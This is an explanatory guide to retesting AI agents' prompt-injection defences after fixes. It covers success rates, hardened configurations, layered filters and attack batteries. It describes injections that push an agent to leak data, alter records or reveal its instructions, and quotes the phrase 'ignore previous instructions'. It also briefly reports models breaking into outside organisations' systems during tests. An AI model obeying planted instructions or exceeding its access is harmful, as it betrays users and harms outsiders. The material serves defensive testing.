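# Retesting AI agent defences after fixes: measuring the risk that remains

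## What a retest asks and the terms it uses

A retest is a second security test, run after developers have changed a system in response to the first. The testers repeat the attacks that worked and record which ones still do. In conventional security testing of networks and websites, a flaw usually has a definite fix and the same input usually produces the same result. Neither is true of AI agents, so retests of them take more care to design and interpret.

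### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act (send mail, edit records, run code) as well as answer. The model receives a task, picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next step. In *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), an account of its own assessments, the law firm ZwillGen argues for testing the whole system because tests of the model alone miss important failures. The system includes the software that coordinates the model's steps, the tools, the permissions, the context that builds up during a task and the environment around it.

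In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, to make it act against its user or operator. The attack exploits the way software combines the developers' standing instructions, the user's task and any content fetched for that task, such as an email or a web page, into one text. The model continues that text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with no built-in separation between the developers' instructions and the fetched content. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruiting software that asks a model to score a CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply.

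An attack on an AI agent can make it take a harmful action. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a blog post by staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" for these attacks. In a later post, CAISI gives the examples of an agent sending out its user's sensitive data and an agent downloading and running malicious code.

Retests are difficult to plan because prompt injection has no complete fix. SQL injection is an older attack that also passes commands off as data. Someone types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Developers can stop it with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the input as data whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can add detectors, train the model to rank instructions above data, or mark outside text as data, and each measure may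 lower the odds of a successful attack. But David C argues that all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and that security teams should treat prompt injection as a lasting risk. The evidence so far supports him. In a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI developers, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Dziemian (2026), writing for the organiser, reports that no model was immune.

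### An invented office assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI office assistant that reads their mail and the company's shared documents, sends mail and edits customer records. Testers sort the attacks on it into four attack classes, each a group of attacks that share the same route into the agent and the same harmful result.

| Attack class (invented office assistant) | Route | Harmful result |
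|---|---|---|
| A, sending data out | Text planted in mail or a shared document | The assistant mails company or customer data to an outsider |
| B, unauthorised record changes | Text planted in mail or a shared document | The assistant alters a customer record without authority |
| C, disclosure of its instructions and tools | Messages typed by a user | The assistant reveals its standing instructions or the list of its tools |
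| D, leaks between users | Messages typed by a user | The assistant shows one user another user's mail or documents |

Classes A and B are prompt injection. In C and D the attacker has an account, either as a member of staff or through a stolen login. Disclosing the tool list does limited damage by itself, but an attacker who knows the tools' names can write better attacks of the other kinds. To identify the worst case, David C suggests asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, which here are the outgoing mail and the customer database.

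### From the first test to the retest

In the first test, the testers attack the agent in its baseline configuration, its state before any repairs, and report their findings. A finding is one flaw together with the attack that exposed it. Someone must be able to run that attack again, so the testers need to keep more than its wording. ZwillGen lists prompts, plans, tool calls, timestamps, logs and configuration changes among the evidence to preserve.

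The next step is remediation, the changes that developers make in response to the findings. For the invented office assistant, they might reword the standing instructions, filter incoming mail, withdraw a permission, or require the user to confirm each change to a record. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to try such changes on a test system and have them approved before putting them into production. It also describes administrators who patch a flaw during the assessment and expect the testers to check it immediately. For an agent, an immediate check has a further weakness, because it tests one fix alone while users will encounter all the fixes together. The retest therefore uses the fully hardened configuration, in which every fix and protection intended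 for deployment is switched on.

People often take the result of that one retest as the answer to three different questions:

1. Is the reported flaw closed?
2. How far has the success of the same attacks fallen?
3. How exposed does the hardened agent remain to someone who responds to the fixes?

The answers can differ widely. Suppose the first test of the invented office assistant produced a class A finding: an email with the hidden words "ignore previous instructions", followed by a request to forward the customer list. The developers install a filter that deletes any mail containing those words. The testers send the email again, the filter deletes it, and the finding looks closed. Several other attacks in the test use the same phrase, so their success falls steeply too. But an attacker who sees the email fail can reword it in a minute, so the company has gained almost nothing on the third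 question. David C warns against filters of this type because a phrase has endless paraphrases.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. If a fix cuts an attack's success rate from 60% of runs to 5%, the flaw is, strictly speaking, still open, but most of the successes are gone. Some fixes improve all three answers. If the developers remove the assistant's ability to send mail outside the company, no rewording of the email will restore it, although an attacker may still look for another way to get the data out.

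Each question needs different evidence. To judge whether a flaw is closed, testers rerun the recorded attack and look for the same flaw elsewhere. To measure how far the attack success rate has fallen, they run the same set of attacks against the agent as configured before and after the fix. To assess the agent's exposure to an attacker who responds to its defences, they use adaptive attacks, which they revise as they see how the defended agent behaves.

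### Retesting in conventional security

Conventional practice mostly addresses the first question. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) sets security rules for organisations that handle card payments. Under requirement 11.4.4, an organisation must correct the exploitable vulnerabilities and weaknesses that a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired or in-house testers) finds, according to its own assessment of the risk they pose. It must then repeat the test "to verify the corrections". Schellman, a firm that assesses compliance with the standard, says this retest focuses on the original findings. The original testers usually do it, but others may if they are qualified and independent of the system.

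NIST's guide is stricter about method. It allows organisations to verify repairs by audit, by retest or even by having staff sign a list of completed actions, but warns that skipping a technical check is risky. When a test team does the verifying, NIST says it can succeed only with "a mirror copy of the original test". Otherwise, a different result could come from the change in the attack or the change in the system.

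The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) describes some of the limits of a mirror copy. A tester who finds a cross-site scripting flaw (a way to run hostile code in a visitor's browser) in one part of a website may not have found every instance of it. The guidance therefore tells organisations to look for the same weakness elsewhere when they repair it. It also calls for a retest of every change and the use of a risk assessment to decide whether to retest the whole system. After a long delay, a new engagement may be required.

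PCI Security Standards Council guidance encourages organisations to configure firewalls and intrusion prevention so that they do not interfere with the test, because conventional testers want to know whether the service itself is sound. This advice does not apply to a retest of a fully hardened agent, where the filters stay on because the purpose is to measure what gets past all the defences together.

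Commercial tools have automated the narrow form of the retest. AWS's *Revalidate penetration test findings* describes how AWS Security Agent, an application-testing service from Amazon's cloud business, checks a repair. The user must first deploy the fix in the original test environment, then select findings from a completed test. The service logs in to the application, re-runs the validation steps for each finding and reports "Active" if it reproduces the vulnerability or "Resolved" if it cannot. It does not search for new vulnerabilities or test other parts of the application. AWS recommends a full penetration test after broad changes.

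This is a sensible product with a clearly stated scope, but it can mislead someone who reads "Resolved" as "safe". Nimrod Zantkern Lavi, a product director at the security vendor Pentera, argues in a contributed article for The Hacker News (2026) that a retest shows the original attack no longer works, while the organisation needs to know that the underlying risk has gone. Pentera sells software that checks for this, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but the filter on the invented assistant's mail shows that he is right about the difference.

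The Council holds that a penetration test that finds nothing typically points to shortcomings in the tester and is weak evidence that the system is secure. A retest of old findings is different because everyone hopes it will find nothing. But the remark still applies to any claim about new attacks, because the strength of an empty result as evidence depends on the effort that went into the search.

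### When the same attack gives different results

In ordinary software, failing to reproduce an attack after a fix is fairly good evidence that the fix stopped that attack, because the same request to the same system in the same state generally gets the same response. A language model usually chooses each token by a weighted random draw, so the same email can cause an agent to leak a file in one run and summarise the email harmlessly in another. Repetition alone can therefore change the measured success rate. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine-learning developers, reports that when CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) repeated its hijacking attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

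If an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works in 10% of runs has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of failing five times in a row, so a tester who tries it only five times will probably miss that it still works.

A finding can look resolved even if the developers changed nothing. If ten findings each have an attack that works in 10% of runs, and each attack is retried five times on the unchanged agent, about six of the ten will look resolved on average. It takes 29 runs to bring the chance of missing a 10% attack below 5%. An attacker who can send the email 50 times has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that runs are independent.

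What five failures show also depends on how often the attack worked before the fix. Suppose it worked in 90% of runs. If the fix changed nothing, five failures in a row would happen by chance in only one of every 100,000 five-run retests, so the tester can safely conclude that something has changed. But the attack may still work, because a drop from 90% to 10% would produce five failures 59% of the time. To put an upper limit on the remaining success rate, the tester needs a confidence bound, which depends on the number of runs. One confirmed reproduction, however, is enough to show that the flaw is still there.

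### Residual risk and the terms for measuring it

Some attacks will probably still work after a fix, so the useful result of a retest is an estimate of the remaining risk. NIST's glossary entry for *residual risk* collects three definitions from its own and related publications. The one from its guide to risk assessments is "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". Another defines it as the risk that remains after an organisation has documented and carried out its risk responses. Neither definition specifies how to measure that risk. For an agent, residual risk can be quantified as the expected harm that remains after remediation, given how often attacks arrive, how often they succeed and how much harm they do when they succeed. Of these three, a retest can estimate only how often attacks succeed.

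To estimate that term, testers assemble an attack battery, the fixed set of attacks that they run against both the baseline and the fully hardened configuration. The battery consists of scenarios, each combining one user task, one place where the attacker can act and one attacker goal. In a class B scenario for the invented office assistant, a user might ask for a summary of a shared contract in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to change a customer's bank details. A run is one execution of the agent on one scenario.

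The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of runs, or of scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two measures can differ widely. If testers run 20 scenarios five times each against the invented assistant, and the attack succeeds once in each of ten scenarios and never in the other ten, the ASR is 10% by runs (10 out of 100) and 50% by scenarios with at least one success (10 out of 20). The second figure is the ASR@5. In general, ASR@*k* is the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and it better reflects the position of an attacker who can keep trying.

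Attacks can also be static or adaptive. Testers write a static attack in advance and don't change it, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defended agent. Testers keep held-out attacks from the people and training processes that made the fixes. Held-out attacks can be static, but because nobody could tune a fix to them, a defence's success against them is a fairer measure of how well it works than its success against the attacks in the original findings.

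These figures mean little without benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. An office assistant that refuses to open any mail would reduce the success rate of attacks sent by mail to zero, but it would be useless to its users.

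## Defining and freezing the hardened configuration

Before anyone runs an attack, the team has to write down what "fully hardened" means. At the company with the invented office assistant, the developers may mean the version on their test server, the security team the version with every filter set to block, and the operations team the version staff use today. If those versions differ, the retest may measure a system that nobody uses. The testers therefore record every part of the agent that affects whether an attack succeeds, prove that each protection works, and allow no changes until the test ends.

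### The configuration record

The record is organised by layer. A layer is a part of the system that can help stop an attack and that the team can change separately. The table lists the invented assistant's layers and, for each one, a check that proves it is live on the system under test.

| Layer (invented office assistant) | What to record | How to prove it is live |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting, any substitute model that may answer instead | Compare the version and settings in the response logs with the record |
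| Agent framework (the software that runs the model's steps and calls its tools) | Version, plug-ins, memory settings | Read the version from the running system, not from the release plan |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Full text | Compare the text that reaches the model with the approved text |
| Input and output filters | Version, rules, thresholds, blocking or logging mode | Send a harmless marked message that the filter must block, and check that it never arrives |
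| Tool permissions | Every tool, the account it uses and what that account may do | Attempt a forbidden action with the assistant's own credentials, bypassing the model |
| User confirmation | Which actions need it, what the user sees, what happens if nobody answers | Start a record change, confirm nothing, and check that the record stays the same |
| Sandbox (the closed-off area where the assistant opens attachments) | Files, programs and accounts within reach | From inside, try to open a dummy file outside the permitted area |
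| Outbound network limits | Permitted addresses | From inside, try to contact a server that the testers own, then read that server's log |

The reasoning setting controls whether a model works through intermediate steps before it acts. It is easy to leave out of the record, but it can change the result greatly. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes how the company tested the model, includes injection tests with reasoning ("thinking") on and off. Without safeguards, attacks on coding tasks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts with reasoning on and 17.44% with it off. In web browsing, attacks succeeded more often with reasoning on, so neither setting is safer in general.

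Recording a configuration as "safeguards on" is not precise enough. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. "Safeguards on" would describe both the 7.6% and the 1.4% configurations.

### Why the record covers both model and framework

A company that builds an agent often buys the model from one supplier and takes the framework from another. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two combine. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that lets a model operate a computer. The researchers ran 205 test cases in 13 attack categories against OpenClaw and five products derived from it, using several models.

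The first comparison was between models within the same framework. OpenClaw completed none of the data exfiltration attacks (smuggling data out) when running GPT-5.4-Mini, and 20% of them when running Kimi-K2.5. However, 71.4% of reconnaissance attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4-Mini. These attacks use the agent to map its surroundings, with commands that can look like routine administration.

Changing the framework made at least as large a difference. With Kimi-K2.5 as the model, attacks that spread from one machine to another succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% of the time in KimiClaw, a commercial service built on OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools, longer chains of steps and more permissive runtime controls. The exact percentages are unreliable because they could come from as few as 12 cases, with one success in OpenClaw and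 eight in KimiClaw. But chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so a model's test results do not carry over to a new framework.

A framework update therefore matters as much to the retest as a change of model. If the developers of the invented assistant upgraded the framework while fixing the findings, the upgrade belongs in the record of changes, even if nobody intended it as a security measure.

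### Proving that each control is live

The checks in the table bypass the model wherever possible. The assistant may refuse a forbidden action even though its permissions still allow it, so testers can only test those permissions by attempting the action directly with the assistant's credentials.

A common mistake is to retest with a filter still in logging mode. Teams often start a new filter in this mode, where it records suspicious messages without blocking them, so that they can count false alarms first. Suppose the invented assistant's mail filter is still in logging mode during the retest. It flags an attack email but delivers it anyway, and the model happens to ignore the hidden instruction. The tester sees a failed attack and a matching alert, and wrongly credits the filter. The check has to establish that the marked message never reached the assistant, because an alert shows only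 that the filter detected the message.

A control can also exist only in the test environment. The developers might add a rule to the test mail server and forget to copy it to the live one, or switch on a protection for test accounts only. To catch this, the testers export the settings from both environments, compare them line by line and explain every difference. They then repeat the harmless checks on the live system. Outbound limits deserve particular care because a failure there can harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests and broke into three organisations' systems.

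Buyers often have little public evidence against which to check a vendor's description of its defences. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that 83% of claimed defences lacked independent verification in the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a 2026 rating of 100 agents. The raters found that isolation of the agent's running code, one of the most important limits on damage, was among the hardest defences to verify.

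The 83% reflects a lack of independent verification, not a failure rate. AIRQ's project lead, Eugene Neelou, told Help Net Security that independent verification means evidence from public sources, so a control that works well but appears only in confidential documents counts as unverified. According to Adversa AI, the security vendor that leads the project, the raters used vendor documents, vulnerability records and outside research on each agent's default configuration. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) calls the rating independent, but the company has a commercial interest in the subject. The finding is still a good reason to ask for test evidence instead of a list of features.

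AIRQ found that when raters assessed the vendor's build and the customer's build of the same platform, the scores could differ by more than the gap between whole classes of agent. A company that has changed the vendor's settings therefore needs to retest its own build.

### Freezing the configuration

Once every check passes, the team gives the whole configuration one identifier and saves a copy of everything in it, including the system prompt, filter rules and permission lists. It turns off automatic updates, requests an exact model version by its full name, and names one person who can approve a change. The team must do the same for the baseline configuration so that the testers can compare the hardened agent with it.

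A company that reaches its model over the internet cannot freeze everything, because the provider may change a default. In tests that Gray Swan ran for Anthropic, Gray Swan's software left the thinking option unset in runs labelled "without thinking", but the default for the newest models had changed to on. Anthropic disclosed the error in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In July, it had reported that 0.39% of attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen with thinking off. The corrected figure was 3.57%. The later runs also counted answers from substitute models, so the setting may not explain the whole increase.

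Testers should set every option explicitly, even where the default is correct, and check the logs for the setting that the provider applied. They should also repeat the liveness checks at the end of the retest, since a control may fail partway through.

If a fix cannot wait until testing ends, the testers close the record, open a new one and decide which runs to repeat, because a change during a test can invalidate the result.

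### Testing the fixes together

Fixes that work separately can still behave badly in combination. Anthropic's coding tests of Fable 5.1 provide an example. The model has a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, which looks for requests related to cyberattacks. When it flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. This is meant to stop people misusing the newer model's hacking ability, not to defend against prompt injection.

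Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1. Anthropic then checked which model had answered and found that Opus 4.8, an older model, had served 95% of the requests that received a valid response. A safeguard against a different danger had redirected those requests. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to the attacks, which succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it served and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

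Comparing the two models is not a fair experiment, because the classifier chose which requests to hand over and may have picked the more dangerous ones. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, the handover made almost no difference, with success rates of 0.06% and 0.07%. But another comparison points to the same cause. In July, Anthropic reported that the automated attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of coding attempts with thinking on. In the September tests, which counted handovers for the first time, the rate was 2.68%, and Opus 4.8 served 57% of the requests. Claude Sonnet 5 made no handovers, and its rate stayed at about 0.3%.

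Testing Fable 5.1 without its cyber classifier would have missed the problem. Testing the classifier alone would also have missed it, because the classifier worked as intended. The weakness appeared only when Anthropic tested the combination that customers use.

### What the safeguards add

Anthropic's browser tests are the clearest published example of how much an agent's exposure depends on the protections around the model. For Opus 4.8, professional attackers prepared prompt injections in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training, with ten attempts allowed in each. With thinking on, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Newer system cards report similar but not identical tests.

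| Model, thinking on | System card | Safeguards in the protected run | Successful attempts, unprotected | Successful attempts, protected | Scenarios with a success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Those deployed at the time | 31.5% | 0.5% | 3.9% (about 5 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 5, July 2026 | Auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5, July 2026 | Auto mode | 3.70% | 0% | 0 of 129 |
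| Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Auto mode | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Auto mode uses prompt injection probes to inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous. The two rows for Opus 4.8 give a rate of 0.5% in one card and 0.08% in the next, so a rate measured with safeguards on needs a description of those safeguards beside it.

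These results come from attacks that were developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused by Anthropic, which warns that they may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. The results also apply only to browsing. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, the safeguards lowered the attack success rate for single attempts from 7.14% to 5.11%. Over 200 attempts, at least one attack succeeded in 7 of 14 test cases without safeguards and in 8 with them, which is not a statistically significant difference.

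The right figure to quote depends on how the model is used. The technology news site VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% applies to two Anthropic products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, and that developers who connect to the model directly do not get those safeguards. For them, the unprotected figure is more accurate until they add their own defences. It is too pessimistic for Cowork users, because Cowork always runs the probes outside the laboratory.

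Many published results still describe the model without the product around it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of the misuse and injection tests of Claude Haiku 5.5 left out additional production safeguards. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5, but a buyer would still need to know which safeguards were running during the tests.

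### Which configurations to run

Comparing the baseline with the fully hardened agent shows the combined effect of all the changes, but not which changes produced it or whether any had no effect. To find out, the testers also run the hardened agent several times, removing a different layer each time.

Suppose the developers of the invented assistant changed five layers. They rewrote the system prompt, added a filter for incoming mail, added another to check outgoing mail for customer data, restricted outside recipients to addresses in the customer database, and required users to confirm record changes. Everything else stays the same in every configuration. "Removing" a layer means returning it to its baseline state, since an assistant with no system prompt would be a different product.

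Each of the five layers can be in its baseline or its hardened state, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations. The layer-removal design uses seven of them: the baseline, the fully hardened agent and five versions with one layer removed. If the attack battery takes 1,000 runs per configuration, this design needs 7,000 runs instead of 32,000. With eight layers, it needs 10 configurations instead of 256.

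The results might look like this, as shares of runs in which the attack succeeded:

| Configuration (invented results) | Class A, sending data out | Class B, unauthorised record changes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 35% |
| Fully hardened | 2% | 1% |
| Old system prompt | 3% | 2% |
| No incoming mail filter | 11% | 3% |
| No outgoing mail filter | 2% | 1% |
| No limit on outside recipients | 14% | 1% |
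| No user confirmation | 2% | 18% |

Removing the recipient limit raises the success rate of class A attacks from 2% to 14%, so the limit stops many attacks that the other four layers let through. The system prompt seems to add little, and the difference of one percentage point may be chance. In class B, nearly all the remaining protection comes from the user confirming the change.

That last result depends on how the testers simulate the user. If their script rejects every change the user did not ask for, confirmation will look almost perfect, but real employees with 40 requests to approve will let some of those changes through. The record should include the rule the simulated user followed.

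The row for the outgoing mail filter needs further investigation, because removing the filter changes nothing. The filter may not be working, perhaps because somebody left it in logging mode. Or it may work well but have nothing left to catch, because the recipient limit already stops the same messages. In the fully hardened result, the recipient limit would mask the filter's failure. If the company later removes the limit so that the sales team can write to new contacts, a broken filter would leave it without a second line of defence.

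A liveness check will show whether the filter is dead. If it is live, the testers can add an eighth configuration that removes both the filter and the recipient limit. If class A attacks then succeed in 30% of runs, compared with 14% when only the limit is missing, the filter is a valuable backup, which the original seven configurations could not show. If the rate stays near 14%, the filter adds little even as a backup.

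Sometimes removing a layer makes the agent safer. For example, prompt injections might succeed less often without Anthropic's cyber classifier, because Fable 5.1 would answer more of the requests itself. Such a result is a reason to investigate how the layers interact, but not enough reason to delete the layer, which may protect against something the test battery doesn't cover. Testers should also check that the fully hardened agent can still do ordinary tasks.

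### When layers miss the same attacks

People often estimate the combined strength of several layers of defence by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose two filters each stop 80% of attacks, so the first misses 200 out of 1,000. If the second also stops 80% of those 200, 40 attacks get through, or 4% of the total. This calculation assumes that the filters' misses are independent, meaning an attack that gets past the first filter is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

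If both filters miss exactly the same 200 attacks, adding filter two achieves nothing and 20% get through. In general:

P(both miss) = P(one misses) × P(two misses, given that one missed)

Testing each filter separately gives only its own miss rate, here 20%. The combined miss rate also depends on how much the filters' misses overlap. If the second filter catches half of what the first misses, the combined rate is 10%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Overlap matters more as filters are added, because three such filters let through 0.8% if their misses are independent but 20% if the misses coincide.

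Similar filters are likely to miss the same attacks. Two detectors trained on the same collection of known attacks will probably both miss an instruction in a language that the collection lacks. A text filter and a limit on email recipients overlap less, because wording that gets past the filter doesn't add an address to the approved list. But the limit doesn't stop an attacker who is already on that list as a customer, whatever the email says.

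Anthropic describes the two parts of auto mode as layers that "fail independently", because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. An attack has to get past both layers, but their misses may still be correlated, since an injection written to look like part of the user's task might evade both. The browser results in the cards do not show whether the misses are independent, because they cover the model only with both protections or with neither.

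Testers can measure the overlap between two input filters with little effort by putting both in logging mode on a separate copy of the system, passing every attack in the battery through each, and counting the attacks that both miss. If each filter in the invented example misses 200 of 1,000 attacks and 120 of these are the same, the combined miss rate is 12%, three times the 4% obtained by multiplying the two individual miss rates. For protections that act later, such as a check on tool calls, testers have to run the agent with each protection alone and then with both, because the actions being checked depend on how the model responds to the attack.

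## Choosing and freezing the attack battery

The comparison requires testers to freeze the attacks as well as the configuration. NIST advises using a mirror copy of the original test but does not specify what to copy. On a website, testers would copy the request that exposed the flaw. But an attack on an AI agent is a piece of language, which an attacker can reword without changing how it works or its purpose.

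### Three meanings of "the same attack"

| What stays the same | What may change | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| The text, character for character | Nothing | Whether the recorded attack still works |
| The technique, or the way the text gets the model to comply | Wording, topic, the document that carries it | Whether the fix stops that kind of attack or only one example of it |
| The attacker's goal and budget | Everything else, including the technique | How often an attacker with those resources still succeeds |

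The hypothetical office assistant's filter, which looks for one fixed phrase, would do well in a retest that repeats the original attack text but badly in one that uses the same technique with different wording.

Replaying identical text gives only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an automated attacker that writes prompt injections and revises the ones that fail. The researchers took one successful attack from each of 351 scenarios and replayed it unchanged on the agent with each of three defences added separately. The attacks succeeded again in 7.7% of scenarios with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. The researchers call these rates lower bounds because their attacker had no chance to adapt.

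Testers need to define a technique before they can retest it. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Under their definition, an attacker can change the topic, the channel and much of the wording and still be using the same technique. For example, a false claim of authority in an email about invoices and another in a shared contract would count as one technique. To retest a technique, testers write several new versions of each recorded attack before they see how the hardened agent responds.

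If testers hold only the goal and budget constant, they have to search for new attacks, which is a separate test from running a fixed battery. The budget also needs a unit. When Damianakis and Psounis gave rival attack tools equal computing budgets, one tool could make 529 attempts per scenario and another only 32. For the invented assistant, the number of emails sent is a better unit because each email gives the company a chance to notice the attacker.

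### When a fix removes the tool an attack names

Suppose the invented assistant used to have a tool for exporting customer lists, and one class A attack tells the assistant to use it. The developers remove the tool, so the recorded attack fails. The customer list may now be safe, or the assistant may still be able to look up the same customers one by one and paste them into an email. In the second case, the attack fails only because it is out of date.

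When a fix removes the tool that an attack names, the testers should keep the original attack and count it as failed, because removing the tool did stop it. They should also run a repaired copy that names the closest remaining tool and changes nothing else, and report both results. The copy stays outside the class total so that one attack does not count twice. If the remaining tool existed before the fix, the testers should run the copy on the baseline too. Otherwise the copy has no "before" figure.

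Sometimes none of the remaining tools can achieve the attack's goal. Testers then record that no repair is possible and keep the scenario in the battery as a failed attack. Dropping it would raise the measured attack success rate and hide the benefit of one of the most effective fixes.

### Dividing attacks by route and harm

Sorting the attacks on the invented assistant by route and harm is useful because the route determines which defences can act on an attack, and the harm determines how serious a success is. Classes A and B share a route, but they need separate results because a limit on outside recipients can stop data leaving by mail but doesn't protect a customer record. An average over all four classes would depend heavily on how many attacks of each kind the testers happened to write.

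Some attacks fit two classes, such as one that alters a record and mails a copy to an outsider. The testers assign each of these attacks to the class whose harm the scenario's success check detects. If both harms matter, they write two scenarios.

Classifying an attack requires its context as well as its text. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies each injection together with the user's task and the system that receives it. For example, a request in a document to send a report to a certain address is just part of the content if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate order if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The source matters too, because many systems trust mail from colleagues more than mail from strangers. Class A should therefore include attacks from a hijacked staff account, which a filter for external mail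 would never inspect.

### Many attacks, few techniques

A large collection of working attacks can contain very little variety. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers train agents on such collections.

The researchers started with two reinforcement learning attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. In each, a language model writes an injection, receives a reward if the target agent obeys it, and learns to write more injections like those that earned rewards. The researchers ran each tool for 250 training steps on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal, against an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-4B. PISmith hijacked the agent at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% of the pairs and produced 4,282.

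The researchers then trained one copy of the agent on each collection, rewarding it for completing the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested both copies on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, a different set of simulated agent tasks, using three attacks absent from the training. One was static, and two were adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per pair. Each copy's score was its worst result across the three attacks. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked on 19 of the 40 pairs, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection.

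He and colleagues think that PISmith's extra successes came from applying a few strategies to more tasks. Once a tool finds a strategy that works, it can easily earn rewards by repeating it. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these act on the surface of the text, so an attacker model can satisfy them by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant words.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. Another model then scored how fully the list explained attacks from outside the collection, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped rising or slowly fell after the early steps.

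PIPETTE's own attack tool uses the same score, *E*, to reward new strategies. The variety reward is zero for a failed attack and 1 − *E* for a successful one, so repeating a known strategy adds almost nothing. The tool reached a score of about 0.60 and collected 8,299 attacks. An agent trained on them by the same method was hijacked on 8 of the 40 pairs, so a larger collection can help if it also contains more strategies.

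The test is too small to show how much variety matters. If the two results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 19 against 11 about one time in ten. The order also reversed under another training method, in which the agent imitates recorded runs free of injections. With that method, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked on 5 pairs and the other on 6. With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith's collection gave the worse result under both methods, but by only one or two pairs.

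The researchers also chose the 40 pairs because static attacks already worked on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. They call this a stress test, which cannot estimate the success rate across all tasks. They do not claim that poor variety is the only cause of the gap, and they have not checked the grading model against human judgement. The experiment is still a good reason to doubt that the number of working attacks shows how thorough a test was.

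A retest has the same problem. If most of a battery repeats one technique, a fix that recognises that technique will push the attack success rate close to zero, even though the other techniques work as well as before. Near-duplicates also make the result look more precise than it is.

A battery built only from the first test's findings contains only attacks that worked, so it has a selection problem similar to that of the 40 pairs. The testers should also keep some attacks that failed, in case the fixes have opened a route that was closed before.

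### Checking the user's task as well as the attack

A defence can stop an attack and still leave the user's task unfinished. He et al. measured both outcomes for Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo, averaging over five static attacks with 420 pairs each. The table gives some of their results.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed with no attack |
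|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after outside text | 17.10% | 49.14% | 60.82% |
| PromptGuard | Discards text that a classifier flags | 10.29% | 25.52% | 63.92% |
| PIGuard | Discards text that a classifier flags | 3.33% | 33.76% | 63.92% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with the user's task masked and compares its actions | 3.86% | 37.67% | 54.64% |
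| CaMeL | Plans the agent's actions before outside text can influence them | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE | Trains the model on varied attacks | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |

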